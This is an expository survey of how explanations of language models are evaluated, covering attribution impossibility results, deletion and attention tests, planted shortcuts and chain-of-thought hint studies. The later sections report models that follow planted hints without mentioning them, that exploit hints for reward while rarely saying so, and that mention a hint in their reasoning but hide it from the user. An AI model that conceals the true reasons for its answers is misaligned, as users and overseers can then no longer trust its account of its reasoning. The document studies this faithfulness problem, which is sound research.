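Bilodeau and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that, for moderately rich classes of models, any complete and linear attribution method can do no better than random guessing at inferring how a model behaves. For example, the method may not reveal whether the output would rise if a feature increased, or whether a feature makes any difference near a given input.

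The idea of the proof is easiest to see with a feature that one can count. Suppose two sentiment models look only at how often "very" occurs in a review:

| Occurrences of "very" | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Model B | 0 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

Suppose models A and B both give a score of 0.4 to a review that contains "very" twice, and a score of 0 to a baseline review without the word. Every attribution method that is complete and linear and ignores irrelevant features then gives "very" an attribution of 0.4 in both models. But a third "very" would raise the score from model A and not from model B, so no rule that predicts this effect from the attribution alone can be right about both models.

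The general proof follows the same plan. It takes any two kinds of behaviour near the input, builds a model for each, and then alters the models farther from the input until their attributions match. This requires two assumptions. First, some of the baseline must lie outside the range of changes that the question is about, so that the models can be altered there. Second, the class of possible models must include piecewise linear functions with enough pieces to represent the altered models. Neural networks easily meet the second condition.

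"No better than random guessing" refers here to the sum of sensitivity and specificity when someone uses attributions to answer a yes-or-no question about models. Sensitivity is how often they say "yes" when the true answer is yes, and specificity is how often they say "no" when the true answer is no. Someone who ignores the attribution and says "yes" at random 70% of the time has a sensitivity of 70% and a specificity of 30%. The two add up to 100% whatever rate the person chooses. According to the theorem, no way of reading a complete and linear attribution can guarantee a higher total across every model in the class. This worst-case result does not mean that the scores are random, or that they mislead about most models people train.

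Bilodeau and colleagues recommend first deciding what question the explanation should answer, then running the model on inputs that test it directly. For example, one can test whether another "very" would raise a review's score by running the model on the review with a third "very" added, and whether "not good" would score higher without "good" by running it on "not". If the question covers a range of changes, one can run the model on many of them. They argue that once the task is clear, these repeated runs can outperform many attribution methods that are more complicated. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) overlooks this proposal when it describes their paper as offering only negative results.

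Arora and colleagues follow the same advice for a model's internal parts. The user defines a task, and training then finds the importance ranking of the parts that best serves it. They argue that the theorem does not apply to their method, mainly because the method optimises the task directly.

However, asking a direct question requires knowing it in advance and having access to the model. A question such as "Which combination of deletions would change the answer?" can also require as many model runs as computing exact Shapley values.

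### What the theorem leaves standing

Defenders of Shapley values can reply that the theorem tests them on a question they were never meant to answer. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) criticizes Shapley values but supports this reply, because it interprets them as answers to the question "Why f(x) rather than E(f(x))?", where E(f(x)) is the model's average output. *On the Connection between Game-Theoretic Feature Attributions and Counterfactual Explanations* (2023) likewise distinguishes dividing up an output from searching for a change that would alter the prediction. On this reading, 0.4 is correct for both model A and model B, because both score the review 0.4 above the baseline.

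The reply is sound, but it gives up much of what people want from explanations. A rejected loan applicant usually wants to know what to change. The 2020 paper adds that there may be no real input for which the model gives its average output, so "rather than the average" may be a comparison nobody would think to make. *Counterfactual Shapley Additive Explanations* (2021) proposes choosing the baseline to fit the question, for example by comparing a rejected applicant with similar accepted applicants rather than all accepted applicants. This makes the comparison more useful, but the scores are still complete and linear, so they don't show what a small change would do unless the baseline is only a small change away from the input.

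A better defence is that many models are less awkward than model B. In *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) point out that LIME recovers the coefficients of a linear model, and that SHAP does the same for models that add up one function per feature. They call an explanation informative if the functions consistent with both the prediction and the explanation form a less complex set than the functions consistent with the prediction alone. Common methods fail this test for broad classes of functions, such as all differentiable functions or all decision trees. Gradients pass it if the model's slopes and curvature are small, and SHAP passes it for shallow decision trees.

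Günther and colleagues proved these results for tabular data, but the same difficulty applies to text. A user can rely on an attribution if the model is simple or stable near the input, which cannot be assumed of a large language model without checking. Günther and colleagues suggest that developers could disclose such properties, or show that an explanation holds for a whole region around the input and not only for one point. They doubt that current methods would be appropriate under Article 86 of the EU's AI Act without such additions.

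The theorem also does not apply to methods that are not complete. A gradient is the slope at the input, so it correctly predicts the effect of sufficiently small changes. A deletion score gives the correct effect of the deletion that produced it, but not necessarily of any other. The scores of −1.2 and −0.4 correctly predict that "not good" would score 1.2 higher without "not" and 0.4 higher without "good". Adding them suggests that deleting both words would raise the score by 1.6, but it would rise by only 0.6. *Sum-of-Parts* proposes scoring groups of features instead of single ones, which would give "not good" one score of −0.6. That score gives the correct effect of deleting the whole phrase, but someone must first work out which words belong together.

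## Tests that delete words or change attention

Attribution methods can disagree even about whether "good" in "not good" should get a positive or negative score, so researchers need a way to compare them. The usual test deletes the words that a method ranks highest and measures how much the model's output changes. Researchers have similarly tested attention weights by altering them and checking whether the prediction changes. The results started a dispute that has continued since 2019.

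### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, proposed two scores that later studies have widely used. ERASER is a collection of seven English datasets in which people have marked the passages that support the right answer. Let p be the probability that a model gives to the label it predicted for the full text x, and let r be the words that an attribution ranks highest:

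comprehensiveness = p(x) − p(x without r)

sufficiency = p(x) − p(r alone)

Comprehensiveness should be high, because deleting the words the model relied on should lower its confidence, and sufficiency should be low, because those words alone should produce nearly the same prediction.

*Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues, 2023) uses the example "I like this movie. The acting is great." A model gives "positive" a probability of 0.7, which falls to 0.4 when the highlighted words are removed, so comprehensiveness is 0.7 − 0.4 = 0.3. Suppose the highlighted words are "like" and "great", and the model gives "positive" a probability of 0.65 when it receives only those two. Sufficiency is then 0.7 − 0.65 = 0.05.

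Each score covers a weakness of the other. If either "like" or "great" would be enough for the model, highlighting only "great" gives a good sufficiency score, but comprehensiveness is close to zero because "like" is still there. Neither score is useful unless the number of words is limited, since highlighting the entire text gives a perfect sufficiency of 0. DeYoung and colleagues therefore delete the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of the words and average the results. On film reviews, with a classifier built on BERT, they found:

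| Source of word scores | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Agreement with human highlights |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.187 | 0.093 | 0.280 |
| Gradients | 0.142 | 0.112 | 0.385 |
| Attention weights | 0.129 | 0.097 | 0.417 |
| Random | 0.058 | 0.330 | 0.259 |

LIME had the highest comprehensiveness on six of the seven datasets, while attention agreed best with the human highlights on five. By these measures, attention was often more plausible than LIME but less faithful. However, LIME has an advantage because it calculates its scores much as the test does, by deleting words and observing the output.

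Deleting words at random also made the model less confident, so LIME's 0.187 means little unless compared with the 0.058 in the row for random scores.

### Texts with holes in them

Deleting words may change a prediction because the remaining text is unlike the model's training data, rather than because the deleted words were important. This is the main objection to these tests, and it also applies to leave-one-out scores. Without "like" and "great", for example, the review reads "I this movie. The acting is." Comparing a method with random deletion removes part of this effect, but perhaps not all of it, since a sentence without its verb may be stranger than one without "the".

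Hsia and colleagues showed how much the scores can depend on such texts. They trained a second BERT model to recognise whether an input was a full text, only the highlighted words, or the text without those words, and combined it with the original classifier. For a full text, the combined system returned the original classifier's answer. It gave the predicted label complete confidence when the input was only the highlighted words, and none when the input was the remaining text.

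On film reviews, the system's F1 score on full texts stayed at 92.4, and the way it chose highlights did not change. But comprehensiveness rose from 0.18 to 0.89 for attention and from 0.38 to 0.82 for LIME. Even for random highlights, it rose from 0.01 to 0.65, well above what any attribution method had achieved with the original classifier.

Simple algebra shows why this is possible. Subtracting sufficiency from comprehensiveness gives a combined score in which p(x) cancels:

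comprehensiveness − sufficiency = p(r alone) − p(x without r)

The combined score therefore depends only on the model's output on two artificial fragments of text. Hsia and colleagues built their system to exploit this, and an ordinary classifier would not behave the same way. But ordinary training does little to determine a classifier's output on such fragments, so a good score may partly reflect arbitrary behaviour.

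### Retraining and masked training

One solution is to train the model on incomplete texts, so that its accuracy doesn't fall merely because the gaps are unfamiliar. Hsia and colleagues describe two versions of this approach. In the first, by Hooker and colleagues, researchers delete the top-ranked features from all the training and test examples, retrain the model, and measure how much its accuracy falls.

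Retraining, however, produces a different model from the one that needed explaining. If researchers delete "great" from every review, the new model can learn to rely on "like" instead, and its accuracy may hardly fall even if the original model depended entirely on "great". Serrano (2024), in *Experiment Design for Hypotheses About How NLP Models Work*, notes that Hooker and colleagues tie the validity of an explanation to the data rather than to one trained model. Their test is suited to finding which words carry information about the label, not which words a particular model used.

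In the second version, by Hase and colleagues, the training data includes randomly masked copies of each example. Researchers can then test the same model they want to explain, but the method doesn't work for a model already in use unless its owner is willing to replace it with one trained this way.

EVAL-X, a related proposal, trains a separate model on randomly masked texts and checks whether it can predict the label from the words an explanation highlights. Its designers wanted to catch explanations that only encode the answer, for example by highlighting a full stop in every positive review and a comma in every negative one. Hsia and colleagues found two simple encoding schemes that still got optimal EVAL-X scores, so training on masked texts doesn't guarantee that a test measures faithfulness.

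Masked training is still used. In *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates*, Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues (2026) train a substitute model to imitate a language model when they can access only its text output. They periodically send incomplete prompts to the real model and train the substitute on the replies, so that it stays accurate on such prompts. They found this step optional on standard benchmarks.

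### Keeping the same amount of text

Another way to soften the test is to use the scores as probabilities. If "great" has a score of 0.9, the test keeps its vector 90% of the time and replaces it with zeros 10% of the time, then averages the results over many random draws. This avoids having to choose a cut-off between important and unimportant words.

Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, found a flaw in this test. A method that gives high scores to everything keeps more of the text, which makes it easier to preserve the output. On film reviews with a Llama model, random scores kept 80 words on average and integrated gradients kept 18. Random scores then looked better on sufficiency, with 0.132 against 0.089. (In this version, higher is better for both measures.)

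Huang and Chan corrected this by raising every score to a power chosen so that the average equals a target π. For example, squaring scores of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 gives 0.81, 0.25 and 0.01, which lowers the average from 0.5 to about 0.36 and keeps the same order. The test then keeps the same expected share of the text for every method. For comprehensiveness, the test reverses the probabilities, so π is the expected share that it removes.

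They compared nine sets of scores, including random ones, on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3. The five datasets covered sentiment (IMDb and SST2), yes-or-no questions (BoolQ) and open-ended writing (TellMeWhy and WikiBio). They varied π from 0.05 to 0.95 and measured how much the next-token probabilities changed, relative to the change from replacing the entire input with zeros.

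For sufficiency, every method beat random scores on average, but no method was clearly best. Random scores averaged 0.427 on one model and 0.365 on the other, while the best methods reached 0.505 and 0.467. For comprehensiveness, Huang and Chan's method, Grad-ELLM, had the highest averages, 0.919 and 0.520, compared with 0.779 and 0.499 for random scores.

The comprehensiveness results are weaker than they appear from these averages. Grad-ELLM's average of 0.919 is high largely because it scored 2.398 on BoolQ. Without that dataset, its average on the same model is 0.550, below the 0.567 of raw attention weights. A score above 1 is also hard to interpret as importance, because it means that removing part of the text changed the output more than wiping out all of it. On SST2, random scores had the best comprehensiveness of the nine methods on one model and the second best on the other.

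Huang and Chan also report that most methods beat random scores only when π was above about 0.5. On SST2 with Llama, for example, most beat random scores at choosing which words to keep only when the test kept roughly 50% to 65% of the input. The model may need that much context to do the task at all, or the methods may rank the most important words in the wrong order, and the experiment can't show which. Huang and Chan acknowledge that it also doesn't remove the objection about unfamiliar inputs, because the model still receives vectors of zeros in place of words.

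### Tracing influence through reasoning steps

When a model writes out its reasoning, its answer may depend on a sentence it generated earlier, which in turn depended on the prompt. The usual approach scores only the prompt's direct influence on the answer. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (Walker and Ewetz, 2025) proposes a method called CAGE that also includes the indirect influence.

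CAGE starts with any ordinary attribution method and applies it to each generated sentence, scoring both the prompt and everything the model has written so far. It sets negative scores to zero and scales the rest to add up to 1. Suppose a prompt has two sentences, A and B, and the model writes an intermediate step and then an answer, with these invented scores:

| | From A | From B | From the intermediate step |
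|---|---|---|---|
| Intermediate step | 0.8 | 0.2 | – |
| Answer | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

Looking only at direct influence, B matters three times as much as A. CAGE passes the intermediate step's 0.6 back to the sentences behind it. A gets 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.58, and B gets 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.42, so A is now the more important sentence. For longer chains, CAGE adds up the contributions of every path from the prompt to the answer. If M is the table of direct scores, with a row and a column for every sentence, the total influence is

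M + M² + M³ + … = M(I − M)⁻¹

where I is the identity matrix.

Walker and Ewetz tested CAGE with five underlying attribution methods. They replaced prompt sentences with end-of-text markers, starting with the highest-ranked, and recorded how quickly the probability of the original output fell. They used Llama 3 8B and Qwen 3 8B on MorehopQA (questions that take several steps to answer) and Facts (a task of repeating some of the claims in the prompt). CAGE outperformed the direct version in all 40 comparisons, by 11% on average. They added Llama 3 3B and Qwen 3 4B for arithmetic word problems, where CAGE again did better in all 40 comparisons, by 16% on average.

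Such consistency is good evidence that the intermediate steps matter for these tasks. But the 80 comparisons are not independent, because they reuse the same examples and rely on two measures of the same kind of deletion. Some winning margins were also tiny, such as 0.184 against 0.185 on Facts. And a prompt full of end-of-text markers is at least as unfamiliar as a review with missing words.

Walker and Ewetz also ran a check without deletion. They inserted irrelevant sentences into the arithmetic problems, so they knew which sentences the answer needed. CAGE spread its scores over the needed sentences better in 17 of 20 comparisons. The average gain of 40% in the paper's abstract comes from this check, not from the deletion tests.

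CAGE discards negative scores, so it can't represent a word that counts against the output, as "cabinet" counts against "are". Walker and Ewetz describe the graph as an abstraction for tracing influence, not a description of the model's internal computation.

### The dispute over attention

In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) tested whether attention weights show which words were important to a prediction. The weights seem suited to this because the model already computes them, they add up to 1, and a large weight on "keys" seems to mean that "keys" was important. For the tests, Jain and Wallace trained recurrent networks with a single attention layer on text classification, question answering and natural language inference.

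They first compared the attention weights with gradient and leave-one-out scores, using a correlation that is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. On IMDb reviews, the correlation with gradients was about 0.37 for a recurrent network and about 0.65 for a simpler network that processed each word separately before averaging. They attribute the difference to the recurrent network mixing the words together before attention applies. The vector at the position of "waste" also contains information about neighbouring words, so a weight on that vector is not a weight on "waste" alone.

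Jain and Wallace next changed the attention weights of trained models while keeping everything else fixed. In one negative film review, the original weights were concentrated on "waste". Shuffling them at random changed the output by a median of only 0.006. Jain and Wallace then searched for weights as different as possible from the originals and found a set that focused on "was" instead, yet the model still gave the review a score of 0.01. They argued that "waste" and "was" could not both be responsible for the score. They found similar alternatives for many inputs in every dataset. Diabetes detection in hospital records was an exception, because a few words strongly indicated the condition and moving attention away from them did change the prediction.

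Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlation results but not the conclusion drawn from the altered weights. Their first argument is that a trained model computes its attention weights with parameters learned together with the rest of the network. Jain and Wallace inserted new weights separately for each text and never showed that any trained model would produce them.

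Their second argument is that several explanations can be valid for the same output. Suppose three words contribute values of 2, 2 and −1. Weights of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 give a total of 1.7, and so do weights of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1. An average IMDb review has 179 tokens, so a search has far more ways to reach the same total with different weights, but the model still used one particular set.

Wiegreffe and Pinter then tested whether the models needed attention by giving every word equal weight. The F1 score on a news dataset fell only from 0.964 to 0.960, so changing the weights there could reveal little about attention. On the diabetes records, it fell from 0.775 to 0.706.

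They also trained complete models to make the same predictions as the original with different attention. This was possible, but the weights differed less than those Jain and Wallace had found. To see whether the new weights were as informative, they gave them to a simple classifier that looks at each word in isolation. Its F1 scores were:

| Weights given to the simple classifier | Diabetes | Anemia | SST | IMDb |
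|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Weights it learned itself | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Original model's attention | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Alternative attention | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original weights were the most useful on three of the four datasets, and the alternative weights were worse than equal weights on two. Attention had therefore learned something about which words matter for the task. This doesn't by itself show that the original model's prediction depended on those words, because a different classifier produced these scores. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) later reported that training models to attend differently did not work for question answering and inference, which supports the view that alternative weights are not always available.

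Serrano altered attention weights in trained classifiers and checked which rankings of the weights best predicted the effect. Higher weights tended to matter more, but rankings based on gradients often predicted the effects better. Serrano concluded that attention is a noisy indicator of importance.

This conclusion still fits the evidence from 2025 and 2026, although current models have many attention heads in many layers. In Huang and Chan's experiments, the last layer's raw attention clearly beat random scores on sufficiency, with 0.493 against 0.427 on one model and 0.461 against 0.365 on the other. On comprehensiveness, the two were about level, with attention at 0.768 against 0.779 on the first model and 0.507 against 0.499 on the second. Rezaee and colleagues describe attention as frequently unfaithful, but they cite earlier work rather than testing this themselves.

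Researchers now often combine attention with other information, as Grad-ELLM does with gradients, but this doesn't always help. When Walker and Ewetz multiplied integrated gradients by attention, the direct version's deletion score hardly changed for Llama 3 8B on MorehopQA (0.470 against 0.474, where lower is better) and got worse for Qwen 3 8B on Facts, from 0.210 to 0.235.

### What a good deletion score can establish

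Researchers can use deletion tests to rank attribution methods for a particular model, dataset and way of removing words, provided that they remove the same amount for each method and include random scores for comparison. If a method can't beat random scores in such a test, the test gives no evidence that the method finds the important words. The ranking may not hold under other conditions. Huang and Chan warn that Grad-ELLM may do less well when words are removed outright in order of rank, and Sarpong and Commey note that studies using the same benchmarks have reached incompatible conclusions about which method is most faithful.

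The method that ranks first may still have missed the words that mattered most, because it was compared only with the other methods tested. Checking whether deleting a different five words from a 50-word text would have lowered the probability more would require trying all 2,118,760 possible sets of five.

Even the best set of words may not explain the prediction. Suppose a model relies on word overlap and predicts that "The doctor saw the lawyer" entails "The lawyer saw the doctor". Deleting "doctor" from the first sentence reduces the overlap and lowers the probability of "entailment", so an attribution that highlights "doctor" gets a high comprehensiveness score. But someone who sees the highlight could reasonably conclude that the model had considered what the doctor did.

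## Experiments with a planted clue

Deletion tests lack a known answer to compare an attribution with. Researchers can create one by adding a clue that determines the correct label and confirming that the model uses it. They then check whether an explanation points to the clue. An explanation that omits it has missed something that drove the prediction.

Sarpong and Commey point out that the planted clue provides a ground truth about what the model relies on, which human highlights alone cannot provide.

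### Made-up tokens in film reviews

*Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2021) gives an example of why developers need such a test. Four attribution methods scored the words of one film review for the same BERT model. One method gave "eastwood" the highest score in the sentence, two gave it the lowest, and the fourth gave it a middling score. A developer could not have told from these results whether the model was judging films by famous names.

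They worked with short film-review sentences, full IMDb reviews and Wikipedia comments labelled for toxicity. To each dataset they added 20% more examples, which were copies of real texts with made-up tokens inserted and the label set by those tokens, whatever the text said. The shortcut took one of three forms:

- **Single token:** one token means label 0 and another means label 1.
- **Token in context:** those tokens determine the label only if a further special token is also present.
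- **Ordered pair:** both tokens are present, and the one that comes first determines the label.

For the last two, they also put one of the tokens into some ordinary examples without changing the label, so that a strange token alone did not mark a text as artificial.

To verify that the models relied on the shortcut, the experiment used test sets in which every text contained it. Models trained on the mixed data got at least 99.7% of these texts right. Models of the same design trained only on the original data got 50%, the same as guessing. Nothing else in the texts predicted the label, so the models trained on the mixed data must have used the planted tokens. Their accuracy on ordinary test data fell by no more than 0.6 points on average.

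Bastings and colleagues then measured precision, the share of the top-ranked words that were shortcut tokens. They looked at the top word for the single-token shortcut and the top two for the others, so a method that finds only one token of a pair scores 0.5. On the short film-review sentences, one version of each method gave these results:

| Model and method | Single token | Token in context | Ordered pair |
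|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, gradient length | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| LSTM, gradient times input | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.92 |
| LSTM, integrated gradients | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| LSTM, LIME | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| BERT, gradient length | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| BERT, gradient times input | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.31 |
| BERT, integrated gradients | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.71 |
| BERT, LIME | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.77 |

Gradient length is the length of a word's vector of slopes, not multiplied by the word's own vector. It was almost perfect for BERT, although it has no sign and so can't show whether a word counted for or against the label. For the LSTM, it usually found only one token of a pair. Gradient times input did well on the LSTM's ordered pairs but badly on all of BERT's shortcuts. Four methods were nearly perfect on the LSTM's single-token shortcut, so testing only that case would not have shown a developer which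 one to choose.

Small details mattered as much as the choice of method. For BERT, averaging the gradients instead of taking their length reduced single-token precision from 0.99 to about 0.4. Bastings and colleagues think this explains why another group, which had averaged the gradients, found planted tokens only 12% to 13% of the time.

These results come from one training run per model, on English tasks with two labels. They do not show which method to use on a current language model.

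### More natural clues and larger models

Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025), in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, used actors' names as a less extreme shortcut than a made-up token that always gives away the label. They trained GPT-2 to classify film reviews after placing one actor only in positive reviews and another only in negative ones, in about 0.3% of the training set. When they swapped the names in new reviews, accuracy on positive reviews fell from 84% with the original names to 54% with the actor from the negative reviews, and accuracy on negative reviews fell from 70% to 33% with the actor from the positive ones.

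When the names appeared in 1% of the training reviews, the model misclassified every review with a misleading name. In a test with rarer names, accuracy still fell by 4 points when the actor's name matched the label only 80% of the time.

Partial reliance is probably closer to what happens with natural shortcuts, but it complicates the ground truth. With the 0.3% shortcut, the name changed only some predictions, so an attribution that ignores the name could be wrong for only some reviews. Researchers have to swap the name in each review to find out whether it changed that prediction.

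Which method performs best can also depend on the kind of clue. Serrano tested this on seven-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2, Mistral and OLMo, using text in which the necessary evidence was clear without planting anything. The evidence for a verb was the words that show whether its subject is singular or plural, and the evidence for the name of a novel's protagonist was the novel's title. Serrano measured how far down an attribution's ranking the first piece of evidence appeared.

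For Mistral's verbs, ranking words by gradient size reached the evidence after 21% of the preceding text, compared with 45% for a random order. For protagonists, the same method needed 26% and a random order only 15%. Llama 2 showed the same reversal. Part of the reversal may come from a difference in scoring, since only the verb scores were contrastive. For OLMo, the method did not beat a random order on either task. Replacing artificial test sentences with more natural ones that the models had written did not change which method Serrano would recommend.

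Ye, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2024), in *Can Input Attributions Explain Inductive Reasoning in In-Context Learning?*, put the clue among the examples in a prompt. Most of the examples fitted more than one rule, and a single example showed which rule was right. A simple attribution method was best at finding that example, and gradient-based methods generally did worse as the models got larger.

Attributions may also miss the effect of removing text. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (Xie and Al-Moubayed, October 2026) scored the directions that a sparse autoencoder finds inside a language model, using pairs of texts that differed only slightly. On a measure where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0.5 is guessing, attributions reached 0.792 when the change had inserted sentiment into a text, but only 0.520 when it had deleted something. If a lender's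 model rejects an application because it does not mention a steady job, an attribution may give no sign that the omission was the reason.

### Hints in questions

Chat models can also explain their answers in words. Many write out step-by-step reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer, and reasoning models have had extra training to make this reasoning long and useful. With chat models, researchers plant the clue in the question and check whether the model's explanation mentions it.

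Miles Turpin and colleagues introduced this test in 2023. According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), they added biasing features to prompts, such as a pattern in the position of the correct answers or an answer attributed to an authority. The features changed the models' answers, but the written reasoning did not mention them.

Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, give an example of how researchers score the test. The researchers ask a model which culture was once known as the temple-mound builders, and it correctly answers "Mississippian". When they ask again and add that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is "Hohokam", the model switches to that answer. One response acknowledges the hint, saying that Mississippian seemed to fit best but that the model should respect the professor's choice. Another does not mention the hint and simply states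 that the Hohokam were the mound builders.

The rate is

acknowledgement rate = switched answers that acknowledge the hint / all answers that switched to the hinted option

Young put 498 multiple-choice questions to 12 open-weight models, testing each question with five kinds of written hint, for a total of 29,880 runs. The models switched to the hinted answer in 10,276 runs and acknowledged the hint in 7,161 of those, or 69.7%. This rate leaves out runs where the answer stayed the same, because they give no evidence that the hint had any effect.

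Models with similar acknowledgment rates can still differ in how often they leave a hint's influence unmentioned. MiniMax-M2.5 acknowledged 73% of the hints that changed its answers and Qwen3.5-27B acknowledged 68%, but hints changed Qwen's answers more than twice as often.

Some switches also happen by chance, and in those cases an account that does not mention the hint would be correct. Chua and Evans found that models changed their answers 1% to 5% of the time because of randomness or small differences in the prompt, compared with about 10% to 30% for the hints. *CRoS* (2026) reduces the problem by using open-ended questions, on which a model is unlikely to guess the hinted answer. It also uses only wrong hints, on questions that the model had answered correctly without them, because a model given a right hint may have worked out the answer itself.

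### How often models mention the hint

Chua and Evans compared three early reasoning models with ordinary chat models. These are the acknowledgement rates for four of their seven kinds of hint:

| Hint | QwQ-32B-Preview | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | DeepSeek-R1 | Best ordinary model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A professor's opinion | 47% | 68% | 59% | 13% |
| A black square beside the answer | 17% | 35% | 25% | 3% |
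| A long argument for the answer | 16% | 47% | 34% | 2% |
| An answer inserted as the model's own | 10% | 0% | 6% | 0% |

When the hint was a user asking "Are you sure?", all the models rarely or never acknowledged it. The reasoning models still did better after Chua and Evans accounted for cases where a model claimed an influence that had not changed its answer, so their advantage did not come only from listing everything in the prompt.

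Chua and Evans suggest that ordinary chat models learn not to mention hints. The models' training often rewards responses that people like, and a confident argument may look better than admitting deference to a professor. When GPT-4o rated pairs of responses that gave the same answer, it preferred the one that didn't acknowledge the hint 63% to 71% of the time, excluding draws. This evidence is indirect, since Chua and Evans had no access to developers' reward systems. Instructing ordinary models to include all relevant factors did not help much.

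Later in 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic gave reasoning models six kinds of hint and reported lower rates of acknowledgement. By Young's account, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of the cases where it changed the model's answer, and DeepSeek-R1 did so in 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it. When training led models to exploit hints for reward, they mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

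In Young's own tests, the rates ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and the size of a model explained almost none of the difference. The kind of hint mattered, but so did the method of judging the responses:

| What the hint claims | Switched answers | Acknowledged, by the strict judge | Acknowledged, by the keyword-first judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model chose this answer before | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
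| A professor believes it | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| A tag in the question gives it as the answer key | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automated grader expects it | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| It comes from a stolen answer key | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The strict judge, a Claude model, decided whether the written reasoning depended on the hint. The keyword-first method accepted any response with a phrase such as "the professor believes" and sent only the rest to a panel of three other models. The professor hint therefore has the highest rate under the keyword-first method but the second-lowest under the strict judge, because a model can easily mention the professor without admitting that the professor changed its answer.

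Young's companion paper, *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026), adds a third method that uses only keywords. Depending on the method, the same 10,276 responses give an overall rate of 69.7%, 74.4% or 82.6%. Young did not check the judges against responses labelled by people, so the study can't establish which figure is closest to the truth.

DeepSeek-R1's rate was 74.8% in Young's study and 39% in Chen and colleagues' study. This difference does not show that the model improved, because Young used more explicit hints and a broader definition of acknowledgement. The provider may also have updated the model.

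Models acknowledge the hint much less often in their final answers than in their reasoning. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 switched answers from 12 open-weight models. In 55.4% of these cases, the model acknowledged the hint in its reasoning but not in the answer shown to the user. In another 11.8%, it acknowledged the hint in neither place.

In mathematics, whether models acknowledge a hint also depends on its form. *Unspoken Hints* (2025) found that models acknowledged correct hints more than 80% of the time when the hint was an equation, but often less than 10% of the time when it was just the answer. A model can work through an equation in its written reasoning, but it can use a bare answer without mentioning it.

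### Are planted clues too simple?

Natural influences are often less obvious than a made-up token or a professor's opinion, so a method that finds planted clues may miss a subtler influence, such as word overlap. Bastings and colleagues deliberately tested only shortcuts made of words, but argue that some natural shortcuts are similar. For example, sentiment models trained on IMDb reviews learn to look for ratings such as "3 out of 10" and largely ignore the rest of the review. The order and closeness of the words matter in these ratings, as they do in the two-token shortcuts Bastings and colleagues tested.

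The objection is therefore a good reason not to trust a method merely because it passed, but a much weaker reason to discount a failure. If gradient times input can't find a token that completely determines BERT's answer, a developer seems to have little reason to rely on it for something subtler in the same model.

*Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) uses more realistic decisions to search automatically for influences missing from models' written explanations. A language model proposes factors that might matter, the system varies each factor in the input, and a statistical test shows whether the decisions change. Across seven models and three decision tasks, the search found unmentioned effects of gender and race in hiring, which earlier researchers had found by hand. It also found unmentioned effects of Spanish fluency, English proficiency and formal writing. Such omissions therefore occur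 outside exam questions with strange hints. However, an effect across many applications does not show that the factor decided any particular application.

### Does leaving out the hint make an account false?

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that the hint test confuses an unfaithful explanation with an incomplete one. A model's computation involves many factors, and a short text has to leave most of them out. They first reproduced the usual result, with three small models failing to acknowledge the hint in at least 80% of switched answers. They then looked for signs that the written reasoning still mattered.

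One of their tests replaces the reasoning with three dots. If the answer changes, the reasoning was contributing to it. This happened in more than 20% of the supposedly unfaithful cases in many settings, and in 60% for one model and hint. Another experiment separates two routes by which a hint can affect the answer. Let p be the probability of the hinted answer, given a question and a passage of reasoning:

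direct effect = p(question with hint, original reasoning) − p(question, original reasoning)

indirect effect = p(question, reasoning written after the hint) − p(question, original reasoning)

The indirect effect of the professor hint was clearly above zero for all three models on all three datasets, even though the reasoning never mentioned the hint. The reasoning therefore helped determine the answer rather than only justifying one the model had already reached.

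Zaman and Srivastava also sampled many responses to each question and estimated the chance that at least one would mention the hint. With 16 attempts and the professor hint, this chance was close to 90% for one model and below 50% for the other two. They take the increase with more attempts as evidence that the single responses were incomplete. This evidence is weak because a model that mentions the hint in only 10% of its responses, independently each time, would still mention it at least once in 16 attempts 81% of the time (1 − 0.9¹⁶). Users also normally see only one response. For the other two kinds of hint, extra attempts made little difference in these small models.

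They acknowledge that their automated judge was poor at detecting mentions of the hint, but their main results held when they kept only responses with no hint words. They claim only that failing to mention the hint does not prove written reasoning unfaithful, not that all such reasoning is faithful.

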